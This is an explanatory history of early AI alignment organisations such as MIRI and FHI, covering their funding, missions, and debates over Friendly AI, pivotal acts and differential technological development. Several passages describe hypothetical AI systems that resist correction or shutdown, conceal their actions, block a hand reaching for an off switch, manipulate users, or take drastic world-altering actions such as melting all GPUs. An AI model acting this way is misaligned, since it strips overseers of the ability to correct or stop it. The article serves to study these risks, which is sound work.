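# Early AI alignment organisations: their aims, their timelines and the judgements on their record

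## The early organisations and the terms of the debate

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity at large, intend. Between 2000 and 2016, a handful of small organisations took up this problem or the wider study of catastrophes that new technology might cause. The oldest is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) followed in 2005, and three more groups by the end of 2016. They began with little money and few staff, on the edge of academia or outside it. Some of their ideas nonetheless spread widely. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history, records that a British prime minister quoted an FHI researcher's book to the United Nations General Assembly. People who know the groups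 well still disagree about what they achieved, partly because the terms of the debate are imprecise.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions differ. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes the goal of the leading AI companies as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do", and includes social skill as well as theoretical physics, which is a higher bar than most intellectual work. Superintelligence is a higher bar still, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. These differences matter for dated forecasts, because a forecast about one milestone cannot be checked against the arrival of another.

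A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. It is best given as a probability distribution, since a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is. MIRI gives a rough range without probabilities. Its staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A timeline is also separate from an estimate of danger, since two people can agree on when AGI will arrive and disagree about how dangerous it will be. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put it at around 10%.

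Work on AI alignment began before it was called "alignment". The Singularity Institute wrote of "Friendly AI", meaning a powerful, self-improving AI whose goals are good for humanity. Soares was one of the first people to use the term "AI alignment", in 2014, according to Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). Searching documents from the early 2000s for "alignment" will therefore miss most of the relevant material.

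The basic worry is that a capable AI system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. Suppose engineers want a planning system to reduce infections in a hospital, but it pursues fewer recorded infections instead. Changing the goal would make things worse by the system's present measure, so a system able to foresee the change has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by concealing what it does or by making itself hard to switch off. This requires neither malice nor a survival instinct, because almost any goal is harder to reach once someone has turned the system off. A weak system could do little to prevent the change. Soares told Exame that present systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that the danger begins when they would no longer fail. The argument assumes that a trained system has something stable enough to call a goal, and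 that its makers will not catch the error while they can still fix it. Many people in the industry are unconvinced. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, sees "zero chance" of AI ending humanity.

### Five organisations

Five groups founded by the end of 2016 worked mainly on the dangers of advanced technology, with AI prominent among them. None has built a leading AI system, although the Singularity Institute at first meant to build one. The count excludes OpenAI, because it develops the technology that the five groups worry about, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, because it studies the effects of AI on society more broadly. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) dates OpenAI to December 2015 and the Leverhulme Centre to October 2016.

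| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Main funders | Size | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, since 2013 MIRI | 2000; now in Berkeley, California | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | Open Philanthropy, cryptocurrency investors, Jaan Tallinn, Thiel Foundation | Spent about $7.1m in 2025 | Active; campaigns for a halt to AI development |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005, University of Oxford | Nick Bostrom | Oxford Martin School, later Open Philanthropy | About 40 staff at its peak | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
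| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012, University of Cambridge | Martin Rees, Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn | Tallinn at the start; later grants include $1m from the Future of Life Institute | One of three centres in an institute that lists 53 people | Active; teaching and hiring |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014, Boston area | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | Elon Musk, later Vitalik Buterin | Small staff; works largely through grants | Active in grants and campaigning |
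| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016, University of California, Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Open Philanthropy | A university research group | Part of the university |

The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute to 27 July 2000. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that winter the investor Peter Thiel led a fundraising drive that matched gifts up to $100,000. Much larger sums came later. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker tied to the foundation Good Ventures, $5.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and $1.6 million from the Thiel Foundation.

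Those are only the donors who agreed to be named. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, first among the largest contributors, just above Open Philanthropy. The named donors appear in descending order of their total giving, so the anonymous investor is probably the largest donor in MIRI's history.

MIRI's spending rose with its income, from $1.65 million in 2015 to between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year in 2019–2024. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve and had a communications team of roughly seven, including Soares and Yudkowsky (MIRI, 2025). That December it set out to raise $6 million, and it later reported $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money, a little over half the target. By then its priority was warning the public, and it did only a small amount of technical alignment research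 in-house.

FHI was part of Oxford University but had few other resources for years. James Martin, a benefactor of the university, paid for its first three years through what is now the Oxford Martin School. The institute initially had three salaried researchers besides its director, and its first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg attributes 60% of its funding for 2005–2016 to the Martin School, 20% to the reinsurer Amlin and 20% to private donors, and the amounts he gives for those three sources total a little over £4 million. Open Philanthropy then granted £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, together more than three times what those sources had given in eleven years. FHI never spent a large part of the second grant, because the faculty it belonged to had limited capacity to hire and later froze hiring altogether. Sandberg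 describes similar friction with the faculty throughout his account of FHI's closure.

The cosmologist Rees, the philosopher Price and the Skype co-founder Tallinn announced their plans for CSER in November 2012, when they had no research centre and no long-term money. The *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a forum post by the centre's acting manager, describes the next nine months. Tallinn's seed donation paid for setting up the centre, including buying out part of the manager's time from FHI, and CSER and FHI applied jointly to the European Research Council. Since November 2023 CSER has belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, as CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) reports. The institute's *People* page lists 53 names in all, so CSER itself is much smaller. CSER's director is Sonja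 Amadae, a historian. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, an advertisement for a post to begin by September 2026, also mentions a master's course in the subject.

Part of FLI's role has been to fund the other organisations. FHI researchers received $1.8 million in FLI's first round of grants, in 2015. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records a recommended grant of $1 million to CSER, and says that FLI's support had allowed the centre to fund a five-year director's post from July 2023. CHAI was the last of the organisations to be founded, in August 2016. Its founder, Stuart Russell, was already an established professor of computer science and had given the keynote address at an AI conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in 2013.

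The five organisations had overlapping founders and funders. Tallinn helped to found two of them and gave $1.6 million to a third, and Open Philanthropy paid for work at three. Praise from one of these groups for another should therefore count for less than praise from an outsider.

### Four questions about a record

"Did MIRI succeed?" can be asked in at least four senses, and a good answer to one may be worthless for the next.

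One way to judge a group is by whether it achieved its aims. In its short history of itself, MIRI writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved in time. Even this judgement needs to specify which year's aims it refers to, since MIRI's mission changed more than once.

The quality of the research is a separate question, and it has two parts. When Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016, it asked its advisers separately how relevant the research programme was to reducing the danger and how much progress MIRI had made on it. A clever theorem may be irrelevant to that danger, and a publication count is even weaker evidence of quality. Sandberg credits FHI with 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but concedes that a fair amount of the early work may have served the terms of grants more than the institute's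 purpose.

Influence is harder to judge than either, because it requires estimating an organisation's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If other people would have raised the same concerns two years later, the organisation gets credit only for raising them two years earlier. Influence can also be harmful. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had done much to publicise and sharpen the alignment problem when very few others were paying attention to it. But it also believed that MIRI's way of talking had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Despite strong reservations about MIRI's mathematical research, Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant, partly in recognition of MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the problem.

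Finally, the aim itself may have been wrong. An organisation could carry out its plan perfectly and leave the world worse off, or fail at a plan that nobody should have attempted. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), a commenter asked which of MIRI's projects had been "home runs", how MIRI could tell that they had met their goals and, separately, how it could tell that the goals were valuable. Most published verdicts on the early groups don't separate those last two questions.

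### Who wrote the accounts

Nearly everything in print about these organisations comes from people who worked in them, funded them or argued with them online. Sandberg, who spent many years at FHI, calls his history of it an epitaph and says it is neither unbiased nor complete. It is still the best single source on the institute, particularly for money and dates, where he cites documents. His explanation of the closure deserves more caution because it relies on testimony from only one side.

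Insiders also contradict each other on small points of credit. Sandberg describes the group blog *Overcoming Bias*, from which the forum *LessWrong* grew, as part of FHI's outreach, while the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Yudkowsky with founding the blog. The *Timeline* also lists MIRI as a co-organiser of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on AI safety, while Sandberg names only FLI. The *Timeline*'s dated entries, many drawn from tax forms and old web pages, are more useful than its commentary, which tends towards praise.

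MIRI describes its past differently on different occasions. On its history page, it says it was founded with the goal of "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI" and turned to alignment within about three years. In its appeal to donors, it says its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research to make such AI possible without catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's understanding in 2016 was that MIRI had spent several of its early years mainly on writing and persuasion, and had begun full-time technical research only in 2013. The history page is the more believable account of the founding, because in it MIRI admits to a goal that is awkward given what it now wants.

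Funders' assessments are worth reading because funders have reason to be careful with their money, but the people involved in these assessments had ties to the organisations. Daniel Dewey, who spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research programme for Open Philanthropy, had been hired by FHI as an AI safety researcher in 2012. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had co-written an FHI report in 2014. Paul Christiano, the adviser most optimistic about MIRI's work, had collaborated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that MIRI's staff reviewed its write-up before publication, and said it could not easily look further afield because few people had the background to judge the work. The published verdict was still largely negative about the research, which makes it hard to dismiss as favouritism.

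Online critics are freer to be harsh, though many belong to the same forums and share most of the same assumptions. Professional historians have written little about these groups. Belfield, writing from CSER in 2020, found limited analysis of a related subject, activism among AI researchers, and noted that much of the discussion appeared in the media or in reports outside academic journals.

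## What the Singularity Institute said it would do, 2000 to 2017

The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, originally wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, a goal it now campaigns against. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) recalls that its founders held this goal because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, there would be little reason to wait, because an AI far wiser than its makers would know better than they did what to do, and would do it.

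The institute's tax returns for 2000–2006 gave a slightly different purpose, to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This suggests that the founders already thought friendliness needed some work. But their views may have been shifting during the first year. Yudkowsky published a programme called "The Plan to Singularity" in January 2000 and regarded large parts of it as obsolete by September. The wording may also be later than the founding, because organisations fill in their tax returns after the year they cover.

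### Why Yudkowsky gave up the first plan

Yudkowsky described his late-1990s reasoning in a series of autobiographical blog posts in 2008. He had argued, roughly, that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it. If life has no meaning, nothing anyone does matters, so one may as well plan for the case in which it has one. On this argument, nobody needs to design the AI's goals, because a sufficiently intelligent mind will find the right ones.

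By Yudkowsky's later account, his mistake was to treat "right" as if it meant "able to persuade any possible mind". There may be no argument that could persuade every possible mind. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a stock example in this field, could learn everything about human ethics and still have no reason to act on it. Yudkowsky first worked on designing an AI's morals as a fallback, in case there was no objective morality for it to find, and the work gradually weakened his confidence in the original argument. He came to think of a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards whatever its goals rank highest, good or bad. The *Timeline* places this change of mind between 2000 and 2003.

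### Two designs for a Friendly AI

In June 2001, in the middle of this change, the institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design for a Friendly AI. It described the features and mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need, and how its psychology would differ from a person's. Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would make mistakes in stating the AI's goals, so he proposed an AI that treats its stated goals as an imperfect description of what its makers meant. Such an AI would have a reason to accept a programmer's correction, because the correction is information about the real goal it is trying to achieve. For example, a hospital planner built this way would treat "recorded infections" as its makers' first attempt to describe the goal, and would change course on learning that they meant actual infections.

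The design's weak point is that the AI must already have the right idea of what counts as evidence about its makers' intentions. If the programmers get that wrong, further corrections may not help, because the AI will misread them too. Yudkowsky did not defend the design for long. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) later published, he said he had thrown out about ten theories before arriving at this one, which was also "crap as it turned out".

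In those years the institute behaved like a group that intended to write the software. In July 2001 it started a project to create Flare, a programming language for building AI, and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. He also planned a book on rationality to attract talented people.

*Creating Friendly AI* is mostly about how an AI should hold its goals. In his May 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky turned to what the goal should be. He proposed that the AI should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed.

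In Yudkowsky's example for a single person, a man called Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Handing him box B would give him what he wanted, though not what he asked for. This is a short extrapolation because it changes only one belief. Yudkowsky named three of the problems with longer extrapolations. "Spread" is the AI's uncertainty about what the improved person would choose. "Muddle" is contradiction among the person's own wishes. "Distance" is the difficulty of explaining the improved person's decision to the person as he is now. In his proposal, the AI should do less where these are large, and it should need more agreement to take an action than to refrain from one.

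Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to write down a list of values, mainly because it would leave no room for moral growth. A list written in 2004 would preserve the moral errors of 2004, just as one written in a slave-owning society would have preserved slavery. He also thought that a few programmers should not decide the future for everyone. If the AI counted everybody's wishes no matter who built it, rival groups would have less reason to fight over its construction. The procedure was only a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace.

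An AI of this kind is a sovereign AI, which acts on its own judgement, without being limited to a particular task, to bring about good outcomes for the world. Nobody has worked out how to compute what it is supposed to compute. In the 2013 conversation the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky asked whether a clever AI might pick up the relevant concept anyway, since what people call flourishing surely differs from whatever gets them to say "yay". Yudkowsky thought it would have no need to, because an AI whose only goal is to predict or manipulate people must learn everything that wins their agreement, including trickery, and its predictions will be no worse if it never separates out what they would want on reflection. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt replied that the AI probably would form a concept of a person's actual desires, as one of perhaps a thousand concepts it used for prediction,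 and that the difficulty would be making it care about that one. By then Yudkowsky had put extrapolated volition "off to the side" as too difficult for the time being.

### The mission in official words

The institute revised its formal purpose several times and moved away from a plain promise to build the AI itself. In the table below, the 2016 entry is a description MIRI gave on a forum, and the earlier entries come from tax returns and bylaws.

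| From | Stated aim | Who would build the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The institute |
| 2007 | Develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI | The institute |
| 2010 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, and otherwise improve humanity's odds of surviving new technology | Not stated |
| 2013 | Ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact | MIRI, but only "as necessary" |
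| 2016 | Do basic research so that the research community is better placed to design aligned systems | The research community |

The institute's official purposes are a poor guide to its daily work. According to MIRI's own history, its main activity from about 2006 to 2012 was building communities of people concerned with existential risk and of people trying to reason better. Its publications also sometimes stated a broader aim than its tax returns did, one that could be pursued without building an AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves do so repeatedly and leave human intelligence far behind.

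In 2013 MIRI narrowed its work to mathematics. It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and it cut back on public outreach in favour of research on Friendly AI. MIRI later called this research "agent foundations", the study of how an ideal reasoner should believe, decide and modify itself. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015, supported the change because he thought nobody else would do the technical work, and that some strategic facts would be discovered only when someone tried to design a safe system. He also thought technical problems attracted stronger thinkers and more academic attention than strategy did. Other groups, including FHI and the Center for Applied Rationality, had also taken over much of the institute's earlier work.

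The bylaws changed in the same year. Muehlhauser was less sure than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build a Friendly AI, and in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) he described the new text as a compromise between them. MIRI's purposes became research, raising awareness, advising people and, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. The clause does not specify who would decide when this was necessary, or on what basis. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to do it, but he would not rule it out.

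Later descriptions leave the clause out. MIRI's FAQ kept the aim of a positive impact and tied it to three technical problems: designing agents that reliably pursue a fixed goal, giving them the intended goal, and coping with errors. An undated description in the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* is narrower still, referring to "formal tools" for designing and analysing general-purpose AI. MIRI (2016), introducing itself to effective altruists before a question session, said it expected the research community to design the aligned systems.

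### "Just go do it": the October 2013 conversation

The fullest record of the plan is a 62-page transcript of a discussion on 27 October 2013. MIRI (2014) edited and partly paraphrased it, so the wording may not match exactly what was said. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three sceptical allies: Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy; Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and now head of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often thought MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what it was.

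Yudkowsky described the mission as "just go do it", because he thought civilisation was not handling the problem and did not expect that to change. MIRI would gather people able to map the theoretical problems, raise the money to pay them, and hold workshops. He had never had much hope of making an AGI project safe by handing it MIRI's results thirty years later. He thought the work could happen outside "MIRI's basement", but only in a project that was far more worried about safety than any then in existence, and had been from the beginning.

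Yudkowsky argued that developers must worry about safety from the beginning because nobody can add it to a finished AI. He gave two main reasons. First, an AI that rewrites its own code risks an error with every rewrite, and an error in the part that controls later rewrites can permanently distort its purpose. Second, testing is a weak protection because a superintelligence will face circumstances that no test covered. Suppose an AI makes its user happy ten thousand times, each time by making the user smile. Its makers conclude that it aims at happiness, but it has aimed at smiles all along. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world in pictures of smiling faces.

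Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible. They argued that a system able to make people smile must understand a good deal about what makes them happy, and that it would be strange to combine such a rich model of the world with such a crude goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes all the time, so a system that broke whenever its surroundings changed would never become powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understands the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers have misunderstood the AI. He also argued that "reality bites back" when a system has a false belief, because its predictions fail and the healthy parts of the system can notice, whereas a wrong goal produces no failed predictions for them to notice.

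That reply shows that competence does not guarantee good goals, which Amodei readily accepted as a matter of logic, but it doesn't show how often the ordinary work of making a system useful will also catch errors in its goals. Amodei suspected that safety and working properly would go together to some extent. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but thought it could work without being safe.

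Steinhardt also thought the choice was a matter of degree. More technical work on safety would let people add it later in development, while building it in from the start would need less technical work but far more persuasion. He thought commercial developers would have to solve part of the problem themselves, because customers would want systems to pursue goals too complicated to specify by hand. He mentioned research in which a program watches an expert drive and infers what the driver is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general version. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected the same answer in thirty years.

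Karnofsky objected to working on Friendly AI first. He thought the problem was so hard that people should first build better tools, including AI that proposes plans the way a map program proposes routes, and then use those tools to work on it. He also thought people would learn more by experimenting with a real AI than from theory alone. Yudkowsky feared that users would follow such a system's plans without understanding them, and he warned that manipulating people is useful for almost any goal. He compared patching the dangers one at a time to a game of whack-a-mole. He thought an AI with no goals at all might be safe, but guessed that it would take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly one.

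Amodei thought they had found the centre of their disagreement when the conversation turned to transparency, or how easily people can see what goes on inside an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out easier than he expected, easy transparency would be the reason. He didn't expect developers to help much, because they look first for methods that perform well and only then for ways to interpret them.

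None of the participants had a convincing account of how MIRI could build a Friendly AI first. Muehlhauser predicted that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning", with an architecture very different from one designed for safety. He thought it was reasonable to object that a non-profit could hardly build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. Yudkowsky said he didn't really think in those terms and that he saw the problem and tried to attract resources to it, which is a weak answer for an organisation whose plan depended on being early.

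Karnofsky wanted the problem to become a large academic field, like string theory, because he thought it was too big for a team that Yudkowsky trained himself. Yudkowsky's first concern was that people invented theories of Friendly AI without trying to break them the way a computer security expert would. Karnofsky thought this habit would vanish once good researchers took the subject seriously, and Amodei objected that Yudkowsky's only evidence of a rare skill came from the field whose importance was in dispute. Yudkowsky's second and more substantial concern was about publication. He estimated that specifying the goal correctly was 10% of the work of building a Friendly AI, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI rigorously enough for the goal to survive. Publishing that 90% would reveal much of the recipe for AGI, and he could not picture a world in which everybody knew how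 to build a Friendly AI and nobody had built an unfriendly one five years earlier.

The visitors understood the state of the technology better. When Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?", Steinhardt told him they were the hottest thing in the field. Yudkowsky then argued that the newer networks were of a different, more transparent kind. The leading AI systems of the following decade were very large neural networks, closer to Muehlhauser's kluge than to anything designed for safety from the ground up. Steinhardt was therefore right about where the field was going, but that is no reason to worry less about the danger, since Yudkowsky feared that people would use effective systems before they understood them.

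Three months later Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that MIRI's trouble with other researchers came largely from culture and communication. In MIRI's (2014) published summary, Steinhardt said he would start from poorly engineered software and the growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people weren't excited about the framing.

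### From a sovereign AI to a pivotal act

Over the next few years MIRI adopted a less ambitious aim, moving from a sovereign AI to a task AGI. The goals of a sovereign AI must be good enough, on the first attempt, to trust with the whole future. A task AGI is a powerful AI limited to jobs that its operators set, so its makers need not settle what humanity wants. They need it to do one large job without side effects that ruin the result, and to let them stop it.

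MIRI's staff use the term "pivotal act" for a single intervention big enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. Yudkowsky's examples on Arbital, a reference site he helped start, included copying human minds into computers and running them at high speed to do the remaining research, and preventing hostile superintelligences directly, perhaps for a limited time. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls staff discussing whether an AI might melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips that modern AI runs on. She suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, and was told this was much too small.

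In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI set out the plan by reasoning backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity needed to get through the period in which somebody could destroy it with AI. Ending that period would require technology that reduced the risk, and the most likely way to develop such technology in time was with task-based AGI. The AGI should be minimal, with only the abilities the job required, because every extra ability was another thing that could go wrong. The project running it would also have to be competent to handle it. MIRI's research was meant to supply the understanding such a project would need.

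People in MIRI's circle acknowledged a drawback to retreating from a sovereign AI to a task AGI. A task AGI does what its operators tell it, so they are tempted to abuse their position for as long as they use it, whereas the builders of a sovereign AI are tempted mainly while they build it. A task AGI is "limited" in the instructions it is given, but the people giving them may still have great power.

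A limited AI also has to be corrigible, meaning it must not resist correction or shutdown, and the 2013 conversation ended on this problem. Yudkowsky asked for an agent that has goals but no incentive to remove its own off switch. Steinhardt suggested one that pursues its goal as well as it can but always stops when a certain light goes on. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an agent would still block a hand reaching for the switch that turns on the light. Steinhardt accepted this and thought the hard version of the problem would have to wait for progress on several others.

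People who knew MIRI's staff think it deliberately switched its aim from a sovereign AI to a task AI around 2015 or 2016, though they aren't sure of the date. Yudkowsky had already described part of the idea in October 2013. He imagined a stage at which researchers think they know what extrapolated volition looks like but don't trust themselves to get it right the first time, so they build a weaker design with people supervising it. He said they should use that design only to get out of their unstable position, and not to "optimize the galaxy". This is close to a pivotal act. By 2017 it had gone from an awkward intermediate stage in the plan to the target.

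### Whether MIRI meant to build it

The 2017 plan calls for somebody to build a decisive AI, and people still disagree about whether MIRI had itself in mind. The best evidence that MIRI once intended to build the AI itself is a video of Yudkowsky that was posted online in 2011, though its recording date is uncertain. In it, he says his job is to figure out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He mentions other activities, such as drawing attention to the problem, but gives the institute's founding logic as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The tax returns of 2000–2006, the search for programmers and the bylaws of 2013 also suggest that MIRI intended to build it. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating the AI.

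Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and has spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembers the organisation's aims differently. He recalls a plan with three parts: make technical progress on alignment, create a large intellectual field that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions about AGI. He says Yudkowsky's essays of the late 2000s gave him the same impression. He also insists that planning to take over the world is different from advising whoever is about to build a very powerful AI to use it for a pivotal act. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, made a similar distinction. He wrote that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop", and that its strategy was separate from the list of things it wanted some group in the world to do.

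These accounts mostly describe different years, so they conflict less than they seem to. Habryka's contact with the researchers began around 2015, and he allows that the plan may have been different before then. For the period up to 2012, the video and the tax returns are better evidence than anyone's memory, and they support the view that the institute meant to build the AI. For 2013 the evidence is mixed even within the leadership. Yudkowsky was keener on building it than Muehlhauser, and a bylaw was written to accommodate both. The October conversation only partly fits Habryka's account, because Yudkowsky said then that he was gathering people to do the research themselves more than people who would influence somebody else, which is a narrower aim than founding a field. By 2016 MIRI was publicly offering its results to other researchers, and Bensinger's distinction fairly describes its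 stated position.

Some of the argument is about how to describe the plan. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of it, first wrote of building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", then changed this to "world-altering" after Habryka and Taylor joined the discussion. Taylor argues that MIRI urged pivotal acts on others while outsiders had no good way to tell how much it hoped to do itself, though she doesn't claim that it certainly meant to act alone. Its intentions became even harder to judge after 2018, when it began to keep most new research private. Habryka concedes that building the AI may have figured more in MIRI's plans during those years.

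## What the university centres and the Future of Life Institute set out to do

Of the five early organisations, only MIRI ever planned to build a Friendly AI. The other four did or funded research, and among them only the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) worked exclusively on AI.

### FHI's remit

When the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) put up its first website in October 2005, it hoped to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects", as Sandberg records. It planned to study how new technology might change human beings and the conditions they live in. AI was only a small part of this at first. FHI had a project on human enhancement, and in 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail to run it. AI was one of several topics at its 2008 conference on global catastrophes,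 where Yudkowsky spoke.

FHI's founder, Nick Bostrom, had already argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that the subject needed more attention. He defined an existential risk as a threat that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that humanity can't learn to handle such risks by trial and error, because it may not survive the first error. Every country and every future generation benefits from reducing them, so no single country has enough reason to pay for it. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. His definition also counted a permanent end to technological progress as an existential disaster, so he could not have supported stopping AI permanently.

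FHI's staff tried to find important subjects early, show that progress on them was possible and then hand them to others. By 2016 they were looking for questions that were critically important, unduly neglected and open to useful new insight. AI became a main subject almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference specifically on AI in January 2011 and hired Stuart Armstrong that year to work on technical AI safety.

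### Differential technological development

In 2002, Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could be fatal. He argued that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

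He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. Bostrom offered the principle as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole, according to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, but it still allows for slowing particular technologies. In one of his examples, a laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, and plans for lethal self-copying devices may already be on the internet. In that case, Bostrom wanted states to restrict and monitor the technology until defences were ready, and to use force as a last resort against a state that refused to take part.

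In 2002 Bostrom thought superintelligence was one of the technologies to speed up. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually anyway. If superintelligence came before dangerous nanotechnology, it could help build defences against it, whereas nanotechnology that came first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument assumes that the superintelligence is on humanity's side and helps defenders more than attackers. The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts the second assumption, and points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more.

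Nielsen objects more broadly that people often can't tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield protects the country that owns it, but may also make that country readier to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. He has heard some people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Door locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar, and public opposition may have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. The principle is clear when applied to vaccines or fire-resistant building materials, but much less so for AI, where the same ability can serve attack and defence.

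### What "Superintelligence" recommended

By 2014 Bostrom was warier of speed. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, summarised his reasoning about computer hardware in *Superintelligence 27* (Grace, 2015). He thought faster hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner, which was probably bad, and would let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they were building. If powerful computers were already plentiful when someone found the right program, the jump to superintelligence would be more sudden and leave less time to respond. Cheap hardware would also help small projects, which he expected to be less careful. He saw one advantage in a sudden jump, because it made a single world-level decision-maker more likely than several competing powers.

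Bostrom reached this conclusion from an "impersonal" point of view, which gives no special weight to people already alive. Someone who cares only about people now alive has a reason to prefer speed, because those people may die within the century and advanced technology might save them. Grace adds that even this person should become more cautious once society has a modest chance of greatly extending life, because the living would then lose much more in a catastrophe.

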